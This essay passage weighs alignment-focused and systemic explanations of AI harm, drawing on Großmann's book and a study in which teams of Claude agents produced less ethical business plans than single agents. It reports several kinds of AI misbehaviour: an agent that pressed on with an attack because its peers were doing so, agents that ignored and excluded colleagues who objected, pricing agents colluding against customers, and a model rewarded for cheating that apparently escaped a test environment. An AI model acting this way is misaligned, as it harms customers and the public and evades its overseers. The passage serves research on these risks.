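In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann tries to join the two accounts. Großmann argues that human values are too varied and changeable to give AI a fixed target, that nobody can guarantee a complex system will meet even a fixed target everywhere, and that systems which do meet their targets could still cause harm together. Großmann uses the Hugging Face attack as an example of misalignment and quotes an agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The fault seems to lie partly in the agent and partly in the group around it.

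The argument about guarantees relies mainly on mathematical results about the worst case. These rule out a general procedure that could check every possible system, but Großmann accepts that they don't rule out successfully checking a particular one. Scale is a more practical worry, because a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

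The claim about harm from aligned systems matters most for the dispute, because if it is true, fixing every AI's goals would not be enough. Whether it is true depends on what "aligned" means. Suppose ten companies each have an AI that can take a shortcut. The shortcut earns its owner $1 million but costs each of the ten companies, including the owner, $200,000. An AI that serves only its owner will take it, for a net gain of $800,000. If all ten do so, each company earns $1 million and loses $2 million. An AI that counted everyone's losses would decline the shortcut, because it does $2 million of damage for a gain of $1 million.

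Systems that faithfully serve their owners can easily do harm together. The Flash Crash is an example, since nearly every program did roughly what its firm wanted. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the same problem among AI agents, and a companion paper applies its proposals to pricing agents that learn to collude against customers. If "aligned" instead means caring about everyone affected, aligned systems would do such harm only if they also misjudged the consequences or failed to coordinate. That can happen, but the Flash Crash is weaker evidence for it because its programs could not consider the wider consequences.

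The most relevant experiment Großmann cites is by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built on the same model. Ten tasks were to write a business plan for a situation in which a real company had ended up in trouble with a US regulator. One was to increase a regional bank's profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software, one to recommend news articles when misinformation drew more views and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a tight budget.

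Teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. Their business plans scored 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who did not know which plans came from teams also judged the teams' plans less ethical.

Transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents working on financial projections or web searches did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. Other agents objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later messages. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

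The experiment still only weakly supports Großmann's strongest claim. An agent that stops writing to a colleague because the colleague objected was not clearly aligned to begin with. Großmann concedes that none of the studies cited on this point shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

Shen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The ethics gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for the business plans and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 for the news task. OpenAI's GPT models showed differences in only some scenarios. Varying the size, structure and connections of the consulting teams across 90 designs had little effect on the results.

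This is a small test of Critch's idea that the process matters more than the agents. Better agents nearly eliminated the problem in two of the three settings but did not reduce the gap at all in the third. Well-behaved agents therefore sometimes make a well-behaved team, but a developer shouldn't assume they will. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) adds that a team can cooperate effectively and still produce unreliable results or pursue undesirable ends. Großmann advises monitoring AI's effects after release, making institutions more resilient and keeping the people who deploy agents identifiable and accountable, which would be good advice even if aligned agents usually formed aligned teams.

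### The case for keeping the accounts apart

An account that includes every cause may explain any disaster afterwards without helping anyone prevent the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists five parts of a sociotechnical system: AI systems, people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives. It acknowledges that the list is not a complete causal model and that an analyst has to supply the connections. Five parts allow 20 one-way influences, each of which may be present or absent, so the list is consistent with more than a million causal diagrams.

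Accident research has already had this problem. Silvast and Kelman (2013) point out in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that an analyst can make the same event count as a normal accident or not by choosing where to draw the system's boundaries. Perrow admitted a related problem with his own grid in a footnote quoted by Leveson and colleagues, where he said he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents.

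In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that attempts to expand Perrow's theory with ideas about power and interest groups ended up replacing it, and that the theory has very little relevance to policy. The concept of misalignment could also be stretched too broadly. Großmann warns that if people decide what an AI's users intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm unintended and blame misalignment for it.

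Chin and colleagues' definition of control runs a similar risk. They say staying in control requires four things: setting and revising goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and enough agreement among the goals of the system's parts. The operators at Three Mile Island could not sense the water level, and the markets of 2010 had too little capacity to absorb a large sale. In Robodebt, the department's savings target conflicted with its duty to pay people correctly. The framework is a good checklist because it fits all three cases, but it does not help predict which condition is likely to fail next.

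Silvast and Kelman still want people to learn and use Perrow's theory, because designers keep ignoring its basic warning. If the two explanations were studied completely separately, researchers could also easily miss a pathway that combines them. Critch complained in 2021 that hardly anyone who thought in technical terms about existential risk also thought that way about processes involving many agents.

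One way to avoid both problems is to keep the explanations separate but test them in the same study. Shen and colleagues could distinguish the effect of a better model from that of working in a team because they tried both models in both arrangements. OpenAI could do something similar with the July incident in a sealed copy of its test environment. It could run the original model and one not rewarded for cheating during training, each under the old and the new rules for responding to alerts. If the second model stayed inside under both sets of rules, better training would deserve priority. If both models got out and responders stopped them in time only under the new rules, the company would learn more from studying its responders.
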